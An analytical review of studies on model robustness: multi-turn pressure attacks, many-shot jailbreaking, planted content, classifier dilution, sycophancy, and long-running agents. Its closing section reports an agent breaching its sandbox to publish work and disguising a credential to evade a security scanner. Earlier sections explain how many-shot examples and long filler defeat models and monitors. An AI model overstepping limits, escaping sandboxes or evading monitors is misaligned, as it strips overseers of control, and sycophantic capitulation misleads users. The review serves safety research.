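Conversational pressure can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* with 700 multiple-choice questions from 39 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they gave it eight challenges in random order. These included asking whether it was sure, insulting it, claiming expertise, claiming that most people disagreed, and suggesting a specific wrong answer. The test measures accuracy under pressure, not refusal.

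The only baseline was GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode. Eight of the nine reasoning models beat it on a score that penalises early mistakes most, but the advantage was modest, between 0.12 and 0.40 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest advantage, which was barely statistically significant ($p=0.046$) and would not be significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

Claude 4.5 was the exception. It had the highest accuracy before any pressure, 95%, but averaged 86% under pressure, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. It switched away from a correct answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions, or 52%. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 40%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 5%. Claude usually returned to the right answer later, though it often switched back and forth.

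The study's design may explain part of Claude's poor result. Li and colleagues challenged each model only on questions it had first answered correctly, so Claude was challenged on more questions than GPT-4o, and probably harder ones. This can't be the main reason, because Grok 4.1 began with nearly the same accuracy as Claude and changed its answer far less often.

The same design also weakens the evidence that models used the extra turns to correct their errors. Li and colleagues suggest this because several models were more accurate under pressure than at the start. But the starting accuracy covers all 700 questions, while the accuracy under pressure appears to cover only those the model had already answered correctly. GPT-5.1's increase from 83% before the challenges to 99% during them therefore doesn't show that it corrected anything.

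Every model still had weaknesses. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against all nine, and claiming expertise was generally the least effective. The reasoning models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, averaging about 94% and hardly differing between right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues think long reasoning inflates confidence, which is plausible, but they didn't measure the same models with reasoning switched off.

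The lack of an on/off comparison also limits the main result, because GPT-4o differs from the nine reasoning models in age, knowledge and training as well as in reasoning. The nine models abandoned between 5% and 52% of their correct answers at least once, which suggests that how a developer trains a reasoning model matters more than whether it reasons.

### What remains of the coupling hypothesis

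The claim that reasoning generally makes models easier to wear down now looks wrong. The reasoning versions of Grok and Kimi resisted multi-turn attacks much better than the non-reasoning versions, and multi-turn attacks are where the claim should be most likely to hold. The contrary results, from o1-mini with very little reasoning and from the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, all come from single prompts.

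Failure-First's broader claim, that an escalating attacker exploits a model's coherence, is harder to judge because nobody measured whether reasoning made Grok or Kimi better at following a conversation. Reasoning may also make a model more vulnerable to escalation, while better safety training in the reasoning version more than makes up for it.

The most direct test would compare the full DeepSeek-R1, not one of its small versions, with DeepSeek-V3, the assistant built on the same base model but without R1's training in reasoning. If Failure-First's escalations succeeded as often against V3 as against R1, reasoning would not explain R1's weakness. The coupling hypothesis would have its first serious support if V3 resisted them and R1 didn't. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* cites an earlier result by Chen and colleagues in which attacks succeeded 35% of the time against R1 and 39% against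 its non-reasoning variant, a small difference in the opposite direction from what coupling predicts.

Even R1 and V3 had different post-training, so the experimenter should also run the same escalations on Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. An adaptive attacker will send each mode different messages, and the two conversations will soon have little in common. The experimenter could therefore stop a conversation just before the non-reasoning mode complies and let the reasoning mode write the next reply. If the reasoning mode refuses, reasoning protects the model even after a long escalation. If it also complies, any advantage it has across a whole conversation must come from avoiding the earlier concessions.

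## Learning from context and its cost in long conversations

Failure-First attributed DeepSeek-R1's weakness to an ability that it did not measure. Researchers can measure in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from the text of a conversation with no change to its parameters. For example, given a few English sentences with their French translations and then one more English sentence, the model will probably translate the last one without being told to.

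A model that adapts to good examples in its context may also adapt to bad ones. Researchers can vary the number of examples and measure both effects on the same scale. In-context learning is therefore the most precisely specified way that a useful ability could make a model less safe.

### Harmful examples and the power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that fills a model's context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They tested it on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, all now long out of date. The more examples they included, the more likely the models were to comply.

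The researchers measured resistance as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply. This number is 4.6 when $p$ is 1% and 0.69 when $p$ is 50%. With $n$ examples in the context, resistance fell roughly as a power law:

$$R(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the starting level, the resistance after one example, and $\alpha$ sets how fast resistance falls as examples accumulate.

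Harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, followed similar power laws. This suggests that the attack exploits ordinary in-context learning, although similar curves can have different causes. Larger models also tended to need fewer harmful examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a post about the study, tentatively attributes this to larger models being better at in-context learning. So among those models, refusal eroded with size when the attack stayed the same.

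Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author, reports that further safety training against the attack raised the number of examples needed but left the scaling law the same. In the formula, training raised $C$ but changed $\alpha$ little.

To see why this matters, suppose an attacker needs to bring resistance down to some level $R$. The number of examples required is

$$n=\left(\frac{C}{R}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling $C$ only quadruples $n$. In a made-up example, a model with $C=8$ has a 50% chance of complying after about 133 examples, and one with $C=16$ after about 533. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.25 while keeping $C$ at 8 would raise the number to about 17,700.

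The same training would look much more effective in a test that used only short prompts. With one example in the prompt, doubling $C$ from 8 to 16 makes the harmful reply about 3,000 times less likely. But an attacker could cancel that improvement with a prompt four times as long. Extending a model's context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens gives the attacker 32 times as much room, so $C$ would have to rise almost sixfold to compensate.

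*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later reproduced the power law on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for such curves in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. In their account, the model starts with a low probability that the conversation calls for a compliant assistant, and each example raises that probability, roughly as in Bayesian updating.

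A simplified version shows how this differs from the power law. If each example multiplies the odds of compliance by $L$, the odds after $n$ examples are

$$\text{odds}_n=\text{odds}_0\cdot L^n$$

With $L=1.1$, safety training that cuts the starting odds a thousandfold means the attacker needs about 73 more examples, however many the attack needed before. Under the power law, by contrast, better training multiplies the number of examples needed.

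In tests on GPT-2 models, Arora and colleagues found that their full law fitted the data about as well as existing laws. A good fit within the tested range is therefore a poor guide to how much protection training gives at much longer context lengths. Arora and colleagues also report that their law predicted when instruction-tuned models would return to behaviour that post-training had suppressed.

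Developers can also add defenses outside the model. Schaeffer reports that modifying prompts reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. This helped much more than the training did, but it protects only products that include the step.

In-context learning could be how earlier concessions lead to later ones, as Salmani and Lewis suspected in their long conversations. But those conversations had at most 51 replies from the model, and many were safe, so the effect should be weaker than in an attack that consists only of examples of the model complying.

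### What "Bigger Is Safer" proves

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its theorem concerns a model much simpler than a language model, with one layer and a simplified form of attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input. The model is given $N$ pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from an unknown linear rule, and has to predict the output for a new input.

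An adversary can make the rules differ from those the model would normally meet, by up to a distance $\rho$. The theorem limits the model's worst-case error:

$$\text{worst-case error}\le\text{ordinary error}+C_1\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+\text{small terms}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $m$ is the width of each attention unit, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Zhang and colleagues use $m$ as a measure of the model's capacity. For a fixed amount of extra error, the tolerable $\rho$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt m$, so a model four times as wide can tolerate twice the change.

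The theorem is consistent with the many-shot results because it uses "robust" in a different sense. In the theorem, the adversary chooses an unusual rule, but the examples still accurately reflect that rule, so a larger $N$ reduces the error. A model that was perfectly robust in this sense would learn whatever unusual pattern its context contained, and a many-shot attack relies on that ability because it works through the examples themselves.

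The mathematical support for "bigger" is also weak. Zhang and colleagues show that the trained model performs ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line, but its formula doesn't contain the model's width, $m$. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ enters the proof through an assumption about how a model's sensitivity falls with width. The result is also only an upper limit on the error, so a smaller upper limit for wide models doesn't prove that they make smaller errors.

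Their experiment on real models addresses the question more directly. They gave 21 models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters a few texts labelled safe or unsafe and asked them to classify another text. They then flipped some of the labels and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 assistants.

| Qwen2.5 size (billions of parameters) | Tolerated with 4 examples | Tolerated with 8 examples |
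|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 59% |
| 7 | 57% | 47% |

Tolerance for wrong labels rises with model size up to 3 billion parameters and then falls. With eight examples, the largest model does barely better than the smallest. In the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT families, the largest model that can do the task also tolerates fewer wrong labels than a smaller one.

Zhang and colleagues report an almost perfect fit between size and tolerance ($R^2=0.999$), but only for the three smaller Qwen2.5 models. The published results with four examples give an $R^2$ of about 0.77 for those models. Across all 21 models, tolerance had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy when the labels were correct, so a large part of the apparent robustness is just the ability to do the task.

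The experiment didn't test refusal. The models only had to label text, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored the same with and without the post-training that makes it an assistant. The results are some evidence that a competent small model can ignore a minority of bad examples, but they don't show how a much larger assistant would respond when every example is bad.

How a developer trains a model to use context may matter as much as the model's size. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer exam questions with eight documents in context. In some training runs the documents were on the same subject as the question, and in others they were on different subjects.

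Training with relevant documents made the models more accurate when the test documents supported the right answer and less accurate when they supported a wrong one. This held across model sizes. Teaching a model to rely on its context may therefore also make it easier to mislead. However, the questions were not about harm, and in smaller experiments on artificial tasks, the effect appeared for simple operations on bits and strings but not for one kind of arithmetic.

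### Planted content in 20 models

A single bad instruction in a long context can also keep influencing the model. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in the context of 20 models with 1.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The study covered ten scenarios and 1,100 runs, with 20 to 100 runs per model.

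The models took up planted content in 20% to 100% of runs, with a median of 70%. The largest model, Kimi K2, did so in 50% of runs.

Wang tested for a trend with model size using only the seven models that had gone through the same procedure. Larger models tended to take up more planted content, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance ($R^2=0.25$, $p=0.256$). The largest of the seven was GPT-4o, which Wang estimates has 200 billion parameters, so the fit doesn't cover models between that size and 1 trillion. Wang rightly describes the result as a failure to detect an effect, not as evidence that there is none.

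Four of the seven models belong to one family, Qwen2.5-coder. Their rates were 20%, 30%, 70% and 60% at 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Wang suggests that the smallest models resisted because they were bad at following any instructions, including planted ones. That fits the idea that in-context learning makes models less safe, but GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini had the same rate, 69%.

The scoring makes all of these rates doubtful. Wang used keywords and similarity of wording to detect planted content, but a reply that corrects a false claim usually repeats the claim's keywords. In a separate check on false facts, the keyword method flagged 83% of the replies that a language model judged to be clean.

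This error may have inflated the failure rate of Llama 3.1 8B, which was 100% in the comparison of 20 models. In another experiment, which used a language model as judge, Llama rejected a planted falsehood every time. Four of the ten scenarios in the comparison used false facts, so if all of Llama's failures on those four were false alarms, its true failure rate would be about 60%. The same error would penalise any model that is good at correcting falsehoods, so it could create or hide a trend with capability.

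The task also made a large difference. GPT-4o mini took up planted content in 28% of runs when recommending code and in 99% when checking code or settings for security problems. That gap is nearly as wide as the range across all 20 models.

These figures measure whether models took up the content. Wang tested only four models for how long its influence lasted. The table lists how many runs still showed that influence at the end of the test, after 10 turns for Llama and 20 for the others. The two Qwen2.5-coder models had identical results.

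| Planted content | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-coder 3B and 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 each | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 each | 5 of 5 |
| False fact | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 each | 0 of 5 |
| Persona | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 each | 5 of 5 |

Only preferences lasted in all four models. Wang's explanation is that a model can check a false claim against what it knows but has nothing to check a preference against. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why both Qwen models accepted the false claim.

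The planted instruction had no effect on GPT-4o mini's first reply in any of the five runs, but by turn 20 it affected the reply in all five. Anyone who tested only the first reply would have judged the model safe. With so few runs, and none of the tested models known to be large, the results can't show whether planted content lasts longer in more capable models.

### Safety classifiers and dilution

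Many products use a safety classifier, a second program that checks the main model's input or output. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of these, counting strict and loose settings separately. They placed a short unsafe passage in neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000.

Recall, the share of unsafe texts that a classifier flagged, fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Recognition of safe texts fell by only about one point, so the classifiers were mostly missing unsafe texts rather than guessing at random.

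The loss varied widely between classifiers. Recall fell from 84% to 69% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and from 56% to 7% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, but about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length were unreadable, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors.

Adding neutral filler in this test both lengthens the text and dilutes the unsafe passage. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues filled other texts with copies of the unsafe passage. Recall then fell by 18 points, compared with 51 with neutral filler. Dilution therefore seems to cause about two-thirds of the loss, and length itself could account for the rest.

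Dilution is also visible inside the classifiers. In six of them, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew. Artificially strengthening that attention in the parts of the network best at finding the passage raised recall by at most 6 points, while removing the filler raised it by 22. Weaker attention in those parts therefore probably explains only part of the drop in recall.

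A simple remedy is to split the text into short pieces and flag the whole if any piece looks unsafe. Splitting, with the size of the pieces adjusted to the length of the text, raised the six classifiers' average score from 65 to 82 on a scale that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms. The test made false alarms less likely, since Chen and colleagues had already removed any filler that a group of classifiers flagged as unsafe. But splitting also helped with filler from real chats, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia.

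The results also matter for the study by Salmani and Lewis, which used Llama Guard 4 as its judge. A long history of talk about weapons could make the judge more likely to flag replies as unsafe, but dilution could make it miss more unsafe replies as the conversations grew. If it did miss more, the real decline in safety would be steeper than the measured one.

### Failure to notice and willingness to comply

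A chatbot that answers a harmful request may have recognised the harm and complied anyway, as Wedd often found, whereas a classifier that misses an unsafe passage has failed to detect it.

Many-shot attacks are more likely to work by making a model more willing to comply than by diluting the harmful content, because nearly all the text in them is harmful. The model could also become worse at recognising harm after seeing so many examples. Replacing the harmful examples with neutral text of the same length would show how much length contributes. Asking the model separately whether the final request is harmful would show whether it can still recognise the harm.

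Classifiers are often language models, so harmful examples can influence them too. When Chen and colleagues tested the six classifiers on many-shot attacks, average recall fell from 93% to 39% as the attacks became 16 times longer. One classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, gave unusable output in 88% of cases because it followed the examples in the text instead of its own output format. An attacker who adds examples may therefore weaken both the model and its monitor. Splitting the text raised recall to 100% for all six classifiers, but the test set contained only attacks, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

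Wang's tests suggest that a model can recognise bad content outside a conversation even when it fails to reject that content within it. Planted content affected 75 of 100 GPT-4o mini runs, whether or not the model was asked to check its answer within the same conversation. In a separate experiment, a fresh copy of GPT-4o mini checked the answers without seeing the conversation, and the number of affected runs fell from 10 to 5 out of 20. That drop could be due to chance, but all eight models in this experiment improved with a fresh check, by 20% to 79%.

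## Accuracy and sycophancy in long conversations without an attacker

A conversation can make a model less accurate even when no one is trying to mislead it. Most people start with a vague request and add details as they think of them, and sometimes they argue for a false claim they believe.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how models perform when a user gives the details of a task gradually. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing a Python function, solving a school maths problem and summarising documents. The model received either the whole instruction in a single message or the same instruction in pieces, at most one per message, from a second language model playing the user.

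Every model did worse on nearly every task when the instruction came in pieces. Laban and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for the drop. They report a fall from 90% to 65% in the introduction, a relative loss of 28%, but an average loss of 39% in the abstract. Their detailed results support the larger figure, since scores averaged over models and tasks fell from about 67 to about 40 out of 100.

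The wording of the pieces explains little of this, because models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance. The scoring even favoured the piecemeal setting, because a model could answer after every message and only its best attempt counted.

### Less dependable rather than less able

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each setting, which let them separate a drop in aptitude from a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the score of a good run (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between that score and the score of a bad run (the 10th percentile).

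Averaged over the 15 models, the score for a good run fell from 76 to 65, while the score for a bad run fell from 53 to 15. The gap between them grew by 112%, to about 50 points. So the models could usually still do the task in a conversation, but their performance varied much more from run to run.

The table shows these scores for a small model, the two models that the researchers included to test reasoning, and the two strongest models overall.

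| Model | Whole instruction, good run / bad run | In pieces, good run / bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 / 16 | 59 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 / 63 | 65 / 14 |
| o3 | 79 / 58 | 68 / 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 / 68 | 71 / 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 / 70 | 71 / 20 |

The stronger models were also much more dependable when they received the whole instruction at once. When the instruction came in pieces, that advantage almost disappeared, even for the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

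Whether accuracy survives growth in capability depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 47 in the piecemeal setting and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 25, so accuracy survives if measured by the failure rate in conversation, which falls as models improve. But both models lost more than a third of their single-message score, and the loss in points was larger for Gemini (31) than for Llama (19). A single-turn benchmark therefore overstates accuracy in conversation by more for the stronger model.

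The results are also relevant to Failure-First's explanation of why DeepSeek-R1 gave way to escalation, which assumes that a more capable model is better at following a conversation. R1 lost 39% of its score when the instruction came in pieces, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 38%. R1 was still more accurate than Llama, apparently because it was better at the tasks rather than at handling the conversation.

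Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models answering too early. A model guesses the missing details, gives a full answer, and then relies on that answer when the real details arrive. The reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer than the others, and longer replies tended to contain more guesses. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message improved performance by 15–20%, while warning the model that the instruction would come in pieces improved it by only about 1%.

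Comparing two reasoning models with 13 others can't isolate the effect of reasoning, though. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of dialogue understanding, tested five model families with reasoning on and off, and all five scored higher with it on, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The gains were smallest on tests for the habit that Laban and colleagues identified, acting too early.

### Newer models and further training

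Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new test as a comparison with giving all the pieces in one message, and the original loss on that baseline was about 36%.

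Results from other tests vary. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools during a dialogue, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points but started at 57.6%. Part of these losses may come from the judge, which didn't see the tool results from earlier requests and so couldn't always identify the source of a model's information. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance, so the loss is common but not inevitable.

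*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that making models larger won't by itself stop them from getting lost, because the cause is a gap between what a user expresses and what the model understands. It proposes adding a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions.

Training may be enough, however. *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed most of the gap in five open models by training each one to answer in a conversation as it already answered complete instructions. This fits the view that models do badly where they had little training, and that developers can correct this without making the model generally more capable. The training also made Llama 3.2 3B less accurate when it received all the pieces in one message.

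### Users who argue for a mistake

A sincere user can also make a model less accurate by insisting on something false. University of Arizona researchers tested seven models for this in long conversations (*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, University of Arizona News, 2026). They checked whether a model affirmed a false statement that the user kept repeating, gave way as the user became more argumentative, and corrected its errors when it had a second chance.

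GPT-3.5, the oldest of the seven, was the most likely to affirm repeated misinformation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which suggests that a model is less likely to affirm a false claim when it has learned more about the subject. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected their errors whenever they had a second chance.

DeepSeek-R1 also ranked as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably interpret the sarcasm. So the ranking is poor evidence that R1 was persuaded.

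Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. Li and colleagues saw similar switching in Claude 4.5, so the problem isn't confined to older models. Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, says the same flaws remained unfixed over the three years of the work. But the newest of the seven models in the study dates from January 2025, so the results can't show how common these flaws are now.

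### Does sycophancy grow with size?

Early measurements suggested that larger models were more sycophantic. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues generated tests of model behaviour automatically in 2022 and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same trend in Google's PaLM models on three of those tests. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion one. Training the models to follow instructions raised it further.

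Those three tests asked for opinions on subjects such as politics, where there is no correct answer. Tests in which a model has a position to defend mostly show the opposite trend. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) recorded the turn at which a model first gave in to a user who kept disagreeing. Larger models held out longer, and so did reasoning models.

On medical exam questions, *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy fell clearly with size in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The trend was weaker in Llama 3, whose 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions were more sycophantic than Qwen3 models of similar size. Many models below 8 billion parameters changed their answers erratically, so a test that counts every change as sycophancy overstates sycophancy in small models and exaggerates the benefit of size.

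*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the disagreement. It examined 13 saved versions of models from five families, at stages from general training to final release, and found two behaviours with different origins. Deference (adjusting an answer to fit a claim in the prompt) was present in every model before post-training. Capitulation (dropping an earlier answer because the user objects) was largely absent before post-training but present in every model after it.

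The PaLM tests seem to measure deference more than capitulation, and deference may grow as models get better at using their context. Capitulation depends more on post-training, so a developer can reduce or increase it at any model size. However, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* notes that models without post-training often just repeat themselves in a debate, so some of their steadiness may come from an inability to respond to the other side.

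Post-training can encourage capitulation because it often rewards the answers people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of those preferences. High confidence doesn't seem to prevent capitulation. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

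### What newer training has changed

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no decline in sycophancy, though newer models should show less of it if developers can train it away. All the models gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, and the small upward trend in sycophancy since 2024 could be due to chance ($p=0.136$). In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for generation 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0.

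In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes with a broader test. They took 969 opening messages, written by ChatGPT users or adapted from such messages, and checked 26 models' replies for nine kinds of unwanted social behaviour. These include flattery and deferring to a mistaken user, but also behaviours other than sycophancy, such as claiming human experiences or failing to disclose that the user is talking to an AI.

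xAI's Grok went from the highest violation rate to the lowest in 19 months, from 67.3% of checks for Grok 3 to 13.8% for Grok 4.7. Three versions of Claude Opus hardly changed between February and September 2026, moving from 30.8% to 28.6%. GPT-6 Astra violated 19.2%. Both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score higher than Grok 4.7 on a general index of capability, so differences in capability don't explain the ranking.

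Size helped somewhat within Qwen3, where violations fell from 61% at 1.7 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion, but rose to 65% in between. Reasoning did not help Claude Opus 4.6, which violated 30.8% of checks without it and between 30.9% and 31.6% at three levels of reasoning. Reasoning does help when a user argues with a model, perhaps because the model can work out the fact in dispute, whereas it has no fact to check a compliment against.

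Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. Grok 4.7 violated at least one check in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of replies. The researchers also chose conversations in which ChatGPT had violated a check only after its first reply, so the increase doesn't show how fast behaviour deteriorates in ordinary use. The ranking of the models is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening messages but 14th in conversations, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in the latter.

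Reducing sycophancy can make a model cold, much as reducing harmful compliance can lead to over-refusal. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but made cold replies significantly more common in seven, so sycophancy evaluations should also measure coldness.

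### OpenAI on long, sensitive conversations

Errors in a long conversation can matter far more when the user is in distress than when the task is a maths problem. In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

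OpenAI's admission is credible because it was against the company's interest. It is also consistent with the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured in three downloadable models, though their simulated user kept pursuing a harmful goal. But OpenAI didn't say in the statement how often safeguards fail or how long a conversation has to be before they do.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in those involving suicide and self-harm.

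These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative increase, safe responses might have risen from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%. In the first case, about three in ten replies would still be unsafe, which would be alarming in a product that so many people use.

### Are sycophancy and weak refusal one trait?

A model that flatters a user and a model that complies with a harmful request may both be too eager to please. If so, training that reduces sycophancy should also strengthen refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this on three Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. (This Wang is not the one who planted content in 20 models.)

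The researchers collected a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of many requests. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find the feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer.

Next, they trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones while artificially increasing that feature's activity. The increase already pushed the model towards sycophancy, so training needed to change its parameters less to produce the behaviour. When they removed the increase after training, the model was less sycophantic than a copy trained on the same answers without it.

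In the largest model, this reduced sycophancy by 62.0%, from about 86% of answers to about 33%. Refusal of 296 plainly harmful requests rose by only 2.1% (1.7 percentage points, or about five requests). In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusal by about 7 points. Adding random features sometimes improved refusal just as much, so the small gain may have been unrelated to sycophancy.

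The 62% is relative to a copy that the researchers had deliberately trained to be sycophantic, so it doesn't show that their method would improve an ordinary assistant. The experiment is still a fair test of the link, because sycophancy changed a great deal while refusal of plain requests barely changed.

A connection did appear when the researchers added a short appeal to each harmful request, invoking feelings such as trust or disappointment. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had reduced refusal under this pressure by 8 points in the smallest model, 25 in the middle one and 28 in the largest. Training with the added feature recovered more than half of the loss in the middle model and about 95% in the largest, and it raised refusal in the smallest above its original level. Wang and colleagues chose these versions after trying several settings, some of them exploratory, so a new test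 might show a smaller recovery.

The two traits probably overlap only in part. Refusing a plain harmful request depends mainly on recognising the harm and acting on it, while continuing to refuse when the user appeals also depends on not being too eager to please. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rarely complied with Cisco's single-turn attacks but ranked near the bottom in Huang and colleagues' conversations, partly because of flattery.

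Wang and colleagues applied pressure through a short addition to a single message, with no earlier conversation. Their experiment therefore can't show whether training a model to be less sycophantic would protect it in long conversations, where OpenAI says its safeguards may weaken.

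## Whether long-running agents keep to their task and its limits

An agent acts by itself, sometimes for days, whereas in a conversation a person decides what to do with the text a model produces. An agent can therefore do harm by overstepping the limits of its task while pursuing the goal its user set. A model that refuses every harmful request may still do this when given a harmless one.

Customers pay for long-running agents because they can keep working. Developers train an agent to try another approach when the first one fails, which is useful for getting past a bug but dangerous if the obstacle is a security barrier. Failure-First argued that the abilities that let a model do complex work also make it easier to attack. In long-running agents the link is more direct, because the persistence that makes them useful can itself be the unwanted behaviour.

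### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a decades-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. During limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, it behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed.

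In one case, a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible found a significant improvement. It had been instructed to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules, but its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it, blocked the submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its work publicly.

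The model failed in two separate ways. It chose the wrong one of two conflicting instructions, as a person might, and then broke through a barrier, which neither instruction called for. Earlier models apparently made the first mistake too, since OpenAI reports that they failed to find a weakness and gave up on the public submission. If so, the new model may have been no more willing to ignore its instructions than they were, though it was more persistent and better at finding weaknesses.

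OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leak did little harm, but the company couldn't undo it.

In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem, found that other systems had successful private solutions, and tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner stopped it, the model disguised a credential so the scanner wouldn't detect it. It wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

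### Why the tests missed it, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods. When earlier models met a barrier, they usually stopped and returned to the user. A ten-minute test will not catch a model that needs an hour to find a way through.

The company's controls also judged actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. An agent can get past such controls with a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result nobody would have approved.

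OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the observed failures, and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It added a monitor that reviews the whole run, not just the latest action, and can pause the session and alert the user. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the agent had done.

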